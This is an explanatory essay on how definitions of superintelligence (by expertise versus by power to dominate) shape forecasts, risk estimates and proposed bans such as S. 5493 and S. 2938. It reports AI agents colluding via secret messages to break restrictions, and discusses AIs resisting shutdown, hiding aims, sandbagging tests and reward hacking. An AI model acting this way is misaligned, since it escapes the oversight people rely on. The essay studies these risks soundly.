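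The reverse order is possible too. If an AI surpassed every expert but its operators kept it as well guarded as the theorem-proving AI on its sealed computer, it would be a superintelligence by the field-based definition, perhaps years before anything met the power-based one. An AI like the one that serves the elected council would meet the power-based definition, but people would not have passed the point of no return, because their decisions would still count.

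An AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks can presumably do AI research, so top-expert-dominating AI shouldn't arrive before the superhuman AI researcher. But either milestone could come before or after a loss of control. A forecaster can therefore, without contradiction, expect AI to surpass every expert by 2028 and humanity to remain in charge for decades, or expect people to lose control first.

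Several forecasters think humanity could lose control to AI within months or a few years. *AI #194*, by Zvi, reports that Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher on OpenAI's board, speaks of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Eli Lifland is "very worried" that humanity might no longer control its future within 3 to 12 months. Kokotajlo told Patel that unless AI companies slow down substantially, misaligned AI systems will probably be "running the show in a couple years". Zvi thinks it possible but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027. Mother Jones describes the idea of governments falling within months as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think in terms of years.

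These forecasters may not all mean the same event. After Lifland's warning, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use "no longer in control" as a euphemism for human extinction and others for something like gradual disempowerment. Another commentator, janus, suggested a concrete meaning: an AI would prevent people from shutting it down if they tried. Forecasts of that event would be much easier to compare but still hard to score, because nobody can tell whether an AI would prevent a shutdown until somebody attempts one.

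The table sets out the main forecasts with the milestone that each one dates.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Definition | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50 percent by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Full automation of labour | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 50 percent by 2116 |
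| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | AGI | Intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs | 50 percent by 2034 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | A company would choose it over the world's best human researchers working without AI | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
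| Kokotajlo, in Patel | Intelligence explosion | Produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50 percent before 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel | Intelligence explosion | Produces AI more competent than any human expert | About 20 percent before 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel | Full automation | For remote work, he has said he means literally everything | Median 2040 |
| Patel | Automated AI research | As good as the best humans at AI research | Within a couple of years |
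| Patel | Superintelligence | At least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | AI that exceeds human ability | About 2028 |
| Lin, in People Matters | Broadly superhuman AI | Matches or beats the best experts in technical, creative and professional work | End of 2027 |
| Christiano, in Zvi | AI takeover | AI takes control from humans | "Material risk" within 6 to 12 months of November 2026 |
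| Zvi | Point of no return | Human decisions can no longer change the outcome | Possible but unlikely in 2027 |

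## How the choice of definition changes the argument about risk

An AI that outdoes the best humans in every intellectual field meets the field-based definition, but it would take control from humanity only if three more things were true:

- It gains the means to dominate people, such as money, weapons or access to computer networks.
- Its aims conflict with human aims.
- It acts on those aims.

An AI that meets the power-based definition can already dominate humanity, which leaves only its aims and its behaviour in question.

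According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the usual worry is that superintelligent systems may have preferences that conflict with human existence and may decide to end it, and that "given their superior intelligence, they will have the power to do so". The power-based definition guarantees this last premise, about means. Under the field-based definition, the premise is the disputed claim that intellect brings power, and the theorem-proving AI on its sealed computer is a counterexample.

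An AI whose aims conflict with people's won't necessarily act on them. It might expect people to stop it, or not care enough about its aims to take risks. The usual reason for expecting an AI to act is that power helps with almost any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that nobody has given a satisfactory general formalisation of this claim. It also notes that Gallow (2024) accepted that some intermediate goals are useful to nearly every agent, but did not think power was one of them. The informal case is still fairly good, since people with very different ambitions compete for money and office, but it only makes power-seeking likely.

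### The same beliefs, two different risks

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI that surpasses humans in every field has a 0.5 probability of gaining the capacity to dominate humanity, and that an AI with this capacity has a 0.2 probability of using it disastrously. Out of 1,000 AIs that surpass humans in every field, 500 would gain the capacity and 100 of those would use it disastrously.

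This person's estimate of how risky a superintelligence is depends on the definition, even though their beliefs about AI stay the same. Under the field-based definition, the risk is 100/1,000, or 10 percent. Under the power-based definition, only the 500 AIs with the capacity to dominate humanity count as superintelligent, so the risk is 100/500, or 20 percent.

Both answers assume that somebody builds a superintelligence, which is less likely under the power-based definition. If the probability that somebody builds an AI that surpasses humans in every field is 0.8, the probability of one that can also dominate humanity is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The overall risk is the same under both definitions, because 0.8 × 0.1 (field-based) and 0.4 × 0.2 (power-based) both equal 0.08.

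The choice of definition could still change what people do about the risk, though. Suppose better security halves the probability that an AI gains the capacity to dominate, from 50 to 25 percent. Under the field-based definition, the risk from a superintelligence falls from 10 to 5 percent. Under the power-based definition it stays at 20 percent, because AIs that are prevented from gaining that capacity no longer count as superintelligent. Someone who looked only at that figure might think the security was useless, although it had prevented half the disasters. Better alignment would lower both figures. This may be one reason people who think of superintelligence as AI that can defeat humanity tend to emphasise alignment, or not building it at all, while Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise restricting what AI can do.

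The example also assumes that an AI must surpass humans in every field before it can dominate them. If another 500 AIs could dominate humanity with narrower abilities, and 50 of them would do so disastrously, the risk under the power-based definition would be 150/1,000, or 15 percent. The risk under the field-based definition would still be 10 percent and would leave out a third of the disasters.

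### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard argument for the danger of superintelligence relies on one notion of intelligence to predict it and on another to call it dangerous. They set out the argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
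2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk for humanity.

Bostrom calls the second premise the orthogonality thesis. In his best-known example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole Earth, including its people, into paperclips.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. We expect a superintelligence to escape human control because we imagine it having *general intelligence*, which is everything a human mind can do and more. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow.

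They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning throughout. If both premises concern general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks false, because humans can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life, so an AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain should be able to do the same.

If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, it is less clear why the AI would be out of control. Go programs are already superhuman at pursuing their goal, and they threaten nobody because they only evaluate moves on the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to realise things about the world outside the game, such as that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that could realise this would fail to realise that some things are more important than winning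 at Go.

Their criticism is strongest against Bostrom's definition, since his superintelligence would presumably exceed humans in ethics too. An AI could meet the definition based on the highest intellectual fields by outdoing mathematicians, without ever considering an ethical question. The power-based definition avoids the ambiguity because it doesn't mention intelligence, but it leaves open whether an AI shrewd enough to defeat humanity would also have the wisdom not to want to.

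### Knowing what is right and caring about it

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but points out that it would need some standard for judging them. A paperclip-making AI that considered preserving ecosystems instead would judge both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to, and would normally keep the one it had. It might switch if, for example, a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the first AI changed its goal, and offered to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it did.

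Häggström admits that this reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent mind can keep a goal like making paperclips. That assumption would be false if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and anyone who knew them would act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that they are all true but gives that some probability, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Even if all three were true, humans might not be safe. If pleasure were the only thing that mattered, a perfectly moral AI might replace us with something that produced more of it.

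The philosopher Leonard Dung gives a simpler reply in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, where he points out that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and not care about their conclusions. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an action to be wrong without some motivation to avoid it, and Dung reports that about 41 percent of specialists in metaethics accept or lean towards this view. But he argues that the view is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If an AI said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, these philosophers would conclude that it hadn't really made a moral judgement, which Dung says is not comforting.

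He also thinks that today's training methods support the orthogonality thesis. Developers can train an AI to excel at earning almost any reward, however pointless. Some AI systems that play video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever, and they didn't start playing the game properly as they became more skilful.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes a view closer to Müller and Cannon's. It argues that intelligence always comes with values because it evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, and that this makes the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. This may well be true of animals, but it doesn't show that the values will be good, since evolution also produced many intelligent people who committed atrocities. A machine could likewise acquire bad values as it learned.

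Häggström and Dung show that a very capable AI could have terrible aims. They don't show that it probably would, because the orthogonality thesis is only the claim that the combination is possible. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, most superintelligent AIs might be decent, and the 0.2 in the invented example would be too high.

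### Carlsmith's estimate

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build the relevant kind of AI at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
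| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build versions that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than versions that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
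| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, strategy or persuasion, makes and carries out plans, and understands what it could do with more power. He doesn't require this AI to be superintelligent. It could be worse than most people at many things, and it might not be able to defeat anyone. He therefore treats whether it could disempower humanity as a separate question, mostly under his fifth premise.

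Carlsmith did not put much weight on the exact result. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the combined probability ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. He also warned that splitting an argument into many steps can make its conclusion look too unlikely. For example, six premises at 90 percent each give a combined probability of only 53 percent. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed the risk was at least 5 percent but thought this figure "much too low".

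The 65 percent for the first premise now looks low as well, since AI has beaten elite debaters at persuasion and solved problems that had defeated the best mathematicians. Raising it to 100 percent and keeping the other figures the same would give a total of about 8 percent. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species. He gave no deadline this time, so the later figure may partly reflect a longer period and not only greater pessimism.

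### Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion

Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident. In their 2025 book, they conclude that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*), everyone on Earth will die. *Book Review* agrees, but says only that everyone would probably die.

Their conclusion is about a much more powerful machine than Carlsmith's conclusion is, one that no group of humans can compete with at anything important. They also assume that somebody has built it, while Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate takes into account the chance that nobody does.

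We can make the two estimates more comparable by granting Carlsmith's first, second and fifth premises, so that people have built the AI and its power-seeking would succeed. The remaining premises then give 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.95, or about 25 percent. The comparison is rough, because Carlsmith might have chosen different numbers for a more powerful machine. But it suggests that some of the gap between 5 percent and near certainty comes from the estimates' different assumptions. Most of the rest comes from disagreement about how hard it is to give an AI the right aims.

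The choice of definition also affects how strong criticisms of Yudkowsky and Soares's book are. Lawfare doubts that misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and also objects that the book leaves open how hard alignment is and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition almost settles whether the AI would succeed, but the question remains open for an AI that is merely smarter than people. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes the AI in the book as "smarter than humans at everything". Readers who understand the book's claim that way need a further argument that being smarter is enough to overthrow humanity.

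Definitions explain only part of the wider disagreement about AI risk. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk by guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. However, across all the topics in the study, speakers left about 40 percent of their definitional premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. Some speakers whose forecasts seemed to conflict may therefore have had different kinds of AI in mind.

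### Dangers from an AI that never seeks power

Carlsmith's 2021 estimate leaves out cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people. For example, the best scientist in the world could be an AI that has no ambitions and only answers whatever its owner asks. It would never try to take over, but its owner could ask it to design a weapon.

Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect AI to help attackers more than defenders, for example by inventing new biological weapons. Others worry that it could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The rival would then be unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Even if AI could do none of this, a government might be quicker to launch its missiles in a crisis if it believed that AI could.

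A reply to Miotti in Persuasion argues that the same AI could develop vaccines against any virus it could design, and perhaps a universal vaccine against all of them. The knowledge does help both sides, but an attacker needs only one virus that spreads, whereas defenders have to detect it, test a vaccine, manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them. Most of these steps are slow, and extra intelligence does little to shorten them. A universal vaccine would give defenders the advantage only if they had developed and distributed it before the attack.

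An obedient AI could also help a few people control everyone else. Rulers have always needed many people to collect taxes, guard prisons and fire on crowds. Those people can refuse, and governments have fallen when soldiers did. If AI could run the administration and design robots to replace the soldiers, a ruler would need far fewer willing people. Rendall and colleagues think that leaders are likely to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. Better alignment would not prevent this if it meant only that the AI did what its owner wanted, but it would help if the AI were also willing to refuse some orders.

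Such dangers may be as large as the danger of AI taking control. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, estimates that if somebody develops AGI by 2070, the resulting risk of existential catastrophe is about 12 percent. It attributes half of that risk to people losing control of an AI and half to other catastrophes, including existing risks that AI makes worse.

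The power-based definition can leave these dangers out, because the scientific AI might be unable to dominate anyone by itself. In the invented example, 500 of the 1,000 AIs never gained the capacity to dominate. If the owners of 50 of those 500 caused disasters with the AIs' discoveries, the risk from a superintelligence would rise from 10 to 15 percent under the field-based definition but stay at 20 percent under the power-based one.

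### When precautions have to start

Under the power-based definition, people have to take precautions before superintelligence exists. Rendall and colleagues write that the only chance to stop a hostile AI would be before it became superintelligent. Waiting until the last moment would also be dangerous, because an AI that expected people to shut it down might strike first, and so might people who feared the AI. Since nobody can measure exactly how close an AI is to being able to dominate humanity, developers would have to stop well short of that point.

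Yudkowsky and Soares call for an immediate halt. Carlsmith thinks that nobody should develop superintelligence until people have a "radically better understanding" of how to do it safely. In his view, the most promising plan at present is to get lucky or to have AI solve the problem for us. But he warns that worldwide restraint could lead to extreme concentrations of power. Any organisation strong enough to stop everyone else from building superintelligence might be tempted to build one itself.

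The field-based definition leaves people more room to learn from mistakes, because an AI could meet it while they were still able to correct it. Carlsmith expected early failures to provide a good number of warnings, which is one reason he assigned a probability of only 65 percent to the premise involving $1 trillion of damage. But warnings help only if people respond to them, and an AI might hide bad aims until it could dominate humanity.

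Waiting to take precautions until an AI met the breadth version would also be a mistake because, as Dung notes, superiority in some strategically important domains might be enough to overpower humanity. If an AI were already better than every general and hacker, it would make little sense to delay precautions just because the best novelists still wrote better than it did.

Precautions against weapons have to start earlier still. An AI no better than an ordinary expert might know enough to help someone build a biological weapon when they would otherwise fail. Developers would therefore have to test models for this ability before release, and protect them from theft, well before any model met either definition of superintelligence.

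## How laws and campaigns define superintelligence

Laws need a more precise definition of superintelligence than philosophy does, because a developer who might go to prison for building one needs to know what counts. The main American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

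Under the bill, an AI counts as superintelligence if it meets either a field-based definition or a power-based one. Sanders and Casar's press release for the bill, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". An AI capable of takeover would therefore be illegal even if it were worse than people at most things. So would the theorem-proving AI on its sealed computer, despite having no power, if it were equally good in most other fields.

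### Changes in the wording

Sanders and Casar described the ban differently when they announced it on 3 September, almost three weeks before they introduced the bill. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A press release from Sanders's office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers instead to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

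An AI that only equals humans satisfies "match or exceed" but not "exceeds". Out of 100 domains, "a broad range" might mean 30, whereas "most" means at least 51. The summary's wording is closer to a definition of AGI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Astra does qualify, the summary's wording covered a product that was already out.

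The condition about power also changed. The summary gives "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as a way of disempowering humanity, while the later release mentions only overthrowing it. This is an improvement, because even a skilled forger of official documents could undermine a government. But an AI could overthrow the American government while Brazil and India kept governing themselves, so the example still lowers the standard from defeating everyone to defeating one country.

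### Which present systems the bill might cover

The bill's cognitive condition may already cover some current systems, depending on which humans they are compared with. The leading models probably exceed a typical adult in most academic subjects, so a prosecutor using that comparison could reasonably argue that the condition covers them. They don't exceed the best experts in most domains, since they are still poor at choosing research projects and learning a job.

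The result also depends on how one counts domains. Suppose an official lists ten domains, and an AI exceeds humans in six, including algebra, geometry and number theory. The AI is illegal because it is ahead in most domains. If the official combines the three mathematical fields into "mathematics", the AI is ahead in only four of eight domains and becomes legal.

Probably no present system meets the condition of being able to dominate humanity, because AI still depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Proving that a later system met it would be difficult, because a prosecutor would have to show that the system would win a conflict with humanity that had not happened.

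Present AI is much more likely to fall under a separate part of the bill. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason in November 2026, explains that this part bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics. Without that list, the phrase would cover almost anything that improves a computer, including a larger memory. The first characteristic is the ability to automate or "greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of the six, and deployment includes use inside the company that built it.

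Schlangen argues that this would outlaw AI that companies already have. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and can "automate research to build smarter AI". By their own description, present models have at least two of the banned characteristics. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research there, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

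Schlangen is probably right that the bill would cover present AI, but "greatly accelerate" supports this better than "automate" does. If automating any part of the research were enough, the bill would have little need to mention accelerating it, and courts usually try to avoid readings that make words redundant. "Automate" may therefore mean doing the whole process without people, which present AI can't do. But doubling the speed of research is a great acceleration in any ordinary sense, and METR attributed most of the speedup to AI.

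Sanders and Casar may not see this as an objection. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar considers it critical that the bill targets recursive self-improvement. Waiting until that process has finished would not stop it. In November Casar told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the next Congress. Schlangen also makes a better criticism, that the present bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. Its wording therefore covers a model that helps human researchers work much faster as well as one that replaces them.

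The criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Developers can't easily know they are taking such a risk if nobody has specified how much acceleration is too much.

### The sponsors' case and its critics

Sanders compares AI companies to drivers racing towards a cliff, who need to brake and not just ease off the accelerator. The release of 3 September gives examples of AI escaping control. In July 2026, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. Sanders and Casar point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous to handle, and argue that none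 has taken meaningful steps to back up its promise.

Some people in the industry agree. The Los Angeles Times quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who supports the bill, as saying an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games."

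None of the incidents required an AI that exceeds humans in most domains. They are good evidence for banning AI that people can't control, but they aren't a reason for the bill to also ban AI based on its cognitive ability. Casar gives a better reason when he warns that superintelligence could kill people if "wielded by the wrong humans". Suppose an owner used an obedient scientific AI to design a weapon. The power-based condition could miss that AI, but the cognitive condition would cover it if it were as good in most other domains.

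The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country on all research into superhuman AI. Responding to the announcement of 3 September, he thought the proposal would leave the United States behind and neglect the harm AI does now. He also called it naive about benchmarking, the use of standard tests to measure AI, and warned that authoritarians could "play games with the rules". This is a serious problem for any ban that depends on test scores, because a government that wanted to keep a powerful model could choose tests on which the model did badly, or train it to do badly on them.

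Raus (2026) objects in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* that no technical, scientific or legal definition can determine when a model has become superintelligent. Raus thinks a broad ban would stop AI from improving at all, and would rather enforce existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft. This is a sensible way to deal with most of what AI does today, but it relies on punishing people after the harm. The main argument for a power-based definition is that people might not be able to enforce anything after an AI had defeated them.

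### Other proposals

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that combines its conditions with "and" instead of "or". Under S. 2938, whose text appears in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a superintelligence must have all of the following characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
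- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially change or improve itself in ways that "could plausibly" let it escape human control, which would create serious new dangers for humanity.

The requirement about cognitive performance in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, is nearly identical to the definition in Sanders and Casar's summary. However, the bill makes such performance one of three necessary conditions, while the summary makes it sufficient. A brilliant AI that only answered questions would therefore be a superintelligence under the summary but not under S. 2938. The bill would also exclude an AI that could overpower humanity through hacking and persuasion but was worse than people at most other tasks. Its requirement about control is easier to meet than it sounds, because the words "potentially" and "plausibly" mean that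 very little evidence is needed.

Such a narrow definition does less harm in S. 2938 than it would in a ban. The bill would make developers submit any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to a Department of Energy testing programme, whether or not it was superintelligent. Developers who refused would pay at least $1 million a day. Officials would use the results to help Congress judge whether a system could become superintelligent and to prepare responses, which might include nationalisation. A mistake about the definition would mainly affect their advice, but under S. 5493 it could send someone to prison or leave a dangerous system legal.

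S. 2938 also defines a "loss-of-control scenario" very broadly. The term includes any case where an AI behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that wrote 200 words when asked for 100 would qualify. This breadth may be useful for collecting reports of faults, but it means the definition covers events far less serious than humanity losing the ability to decide its own future.

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The statement defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, a demanding field-based definition that present AI clearly doesn't meet. This wording works well for a petition, since signatories need only a rough idea of what they oppose. A law with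 the same wording would allow an AI that was better than everyone at strategy, hacking and biology but mediocre at several other kinds of work.

Raus reports that the British MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's support, has proposed legislation similar to the American ban. ControlAI's own draft bill takes the opposite approach to the Future of Life Institute, since it classifies an AI by what it could do to the state's main institutions. Like S. 5493, the draft lists precursors, but an AI has one only if it can use the skill independently, so a model that could only help human hackers would not have one. S. 5493 also covers AI that greatly accelerates the work of human researchers, so a model that doubled their speed would have a precursor characteristic even if it could do nothing without them.

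### The executive order that renamed AI

On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Donald Trump gave the word a third meaning. The executive order reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The change applies to official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but not statutes. Trump had told the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. He also promised to encourage superintelligence rather than restrain it, and Common Dreams concluded from his remarks that he didn't know the word already had a specific meaning.

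The order defines Super Intelligence as everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, this means machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, for objectives that humans define. The definition doesn't require a system to outperform humans at anything, so film recommenders and spam filters meet it.

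This definition was supposed to be temporary. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition for Congress to enact. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* adds that the proposal must assess whether the new definition should modify or replace the existing definition of AI. It is unclear whether the adviser met the deadline. The order requires him to submit the proposal to the President but doesn't require anyone to publish it, so the White House could have an unpublished definition.

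The order does require the definition to reflect the capabilities described in the order's opening section, which are mainly about AI amplifying human ingenuity and helping Americans achieve what was previously impossible. Such a definition would concern what people can do with AI. It would be neither field-based nor power-based, because AI could help people do new things without outdoing the best humans or being able to defeat anyone.

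Replacing the statutory definition would also affect laws that have nothing to do with superintelligence. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout federal law but kept the old meaning, little would change except the name. If it also limited the term to the most advanced models, laws written for all AI would no longer cover ordinary systems unless Congress made an exception.

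The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Ability required | Power or escape from control required | How the conditions combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5493, summary of 3 September | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks | Can plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment | Either is enough |
| S. 5493, release of 23 September | Exceeds humans across most domains | Can destroy or disempower humanity | Either is enough |
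| S. 2938 | Matches or exceeds humans across most domains or tasks, and works autonomously for long periods | Might change itself in ways that circumvent human control | All are necessary |
| Future of Life Institute | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | None | Ability alone |
| ControlAI's British draft | None | Can overcome or evade the state's main institutions and seriously damage national security | Power alone |
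| Executive order | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | None | Any AI qualifies |

### Testing a definition before anyone builds the system

A ban on development has to apply before the banned system exists, when nobody can test what it does. Regulators can measure some things in advance, and the easiest is the computing power a developer plans to use. For example, 20,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second do 8 × 10¹⁸ together, so they would pass the threshold in S. 2938 after about 145 days. An inspector who knew the number of chips and the schedule could work this out before training began.

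However, computing power is only a rough guide to ability. A huge weather-forecasting model might pass Hawley and Blumenthal's threshold without being dangerous, and a cleverly designed model might be dangerous even if it used less computing power. The threshold is also 10,000 times lower than the 10³⁰ operations that Karnofsky assumed for training a human-level AI. It is more useful for choosing which models officials should examine than for identifying superintelligence.

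To apply a field-based definition in advance, regulators would have to predict a model's abilities from those of smaller or earlier models. They could then test the model at intervals during training and order the developer to stop if it came too close to the limit. But even developers are bad at predicting particular abilities. The Riemann proof, for instance, surprised Anthropic. Developers would also have a reason to make a model score badly on the tests, because they would lose an expensive model if it passed the limit. Even with perfect tests, a regulator using this definition would ban harmless scientific systems and approve a specialised hacking system that could do serious damage.

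A power-based definition is even harder to test. Regulators could measure how much unauthorised access an earlier model gained in a copy of a real computer network, but they might still approve a dangerous successor. It could combine skills that they had tested only separately, or behave well until it was strong enough to dominate humanity. Their verdict could also become wrong without any change to the model, because an AI that couldn't overpower anyone in a laboratory might be able to after its owner connected it to factories and robots. A licence would therefore have to specify where the system ran and what it could control, and regulators would have to review it whenever either changed.

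None of these proposals defines superintelligence by comparing an AI with a group of people, probably for good reason. Officials couldn't compare an AI with what a whole research field had achieved in ten years until the AI existed, so they would probably act too late to stop a dangerous one, although they would rarely ban a weak system by mistake.

Whether a system must meet just one condition or all of them affects which mistakes are most common. Suppose a regulator tests a harmless system for both conditions in S. 5493 and all six precursors, and each test has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 percent. Requiring every condition, as S. 2938 does, makes it more likely that the regulator will miss a real superintelligence. If three independent tests each recognise one 90 percent of the time,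 all three will do so 0.9³ of the time, or about 73 percent, and the regulator will miss more than a quarter of real cases. The same flaw might affect several tests at once, which would make both mistakes less likely than these figures suggest, but legislators would still have to decide which mistake is worse.

Marcus recommends wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute that avoids defining superintelligence. It would let developers continue to build narrow tools and systems well below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. They could build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that those systems had sufficient alignment, control and oversight. Regulators would compare a planned system with existing models, which is much easier than comparing it with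 a superintelligence that nobody has seen.

The authority would still have to predict the new system's abilities and decide how much assurance was enough. It would also stop some safe systems because their developers couldn't prove they were safe. That could be a large loss if one of those systems would have cured a disease, but the authority could reverse its decision when better evidence arrived. It might not be able to reverse the approval of an AI that could defeat humanity.
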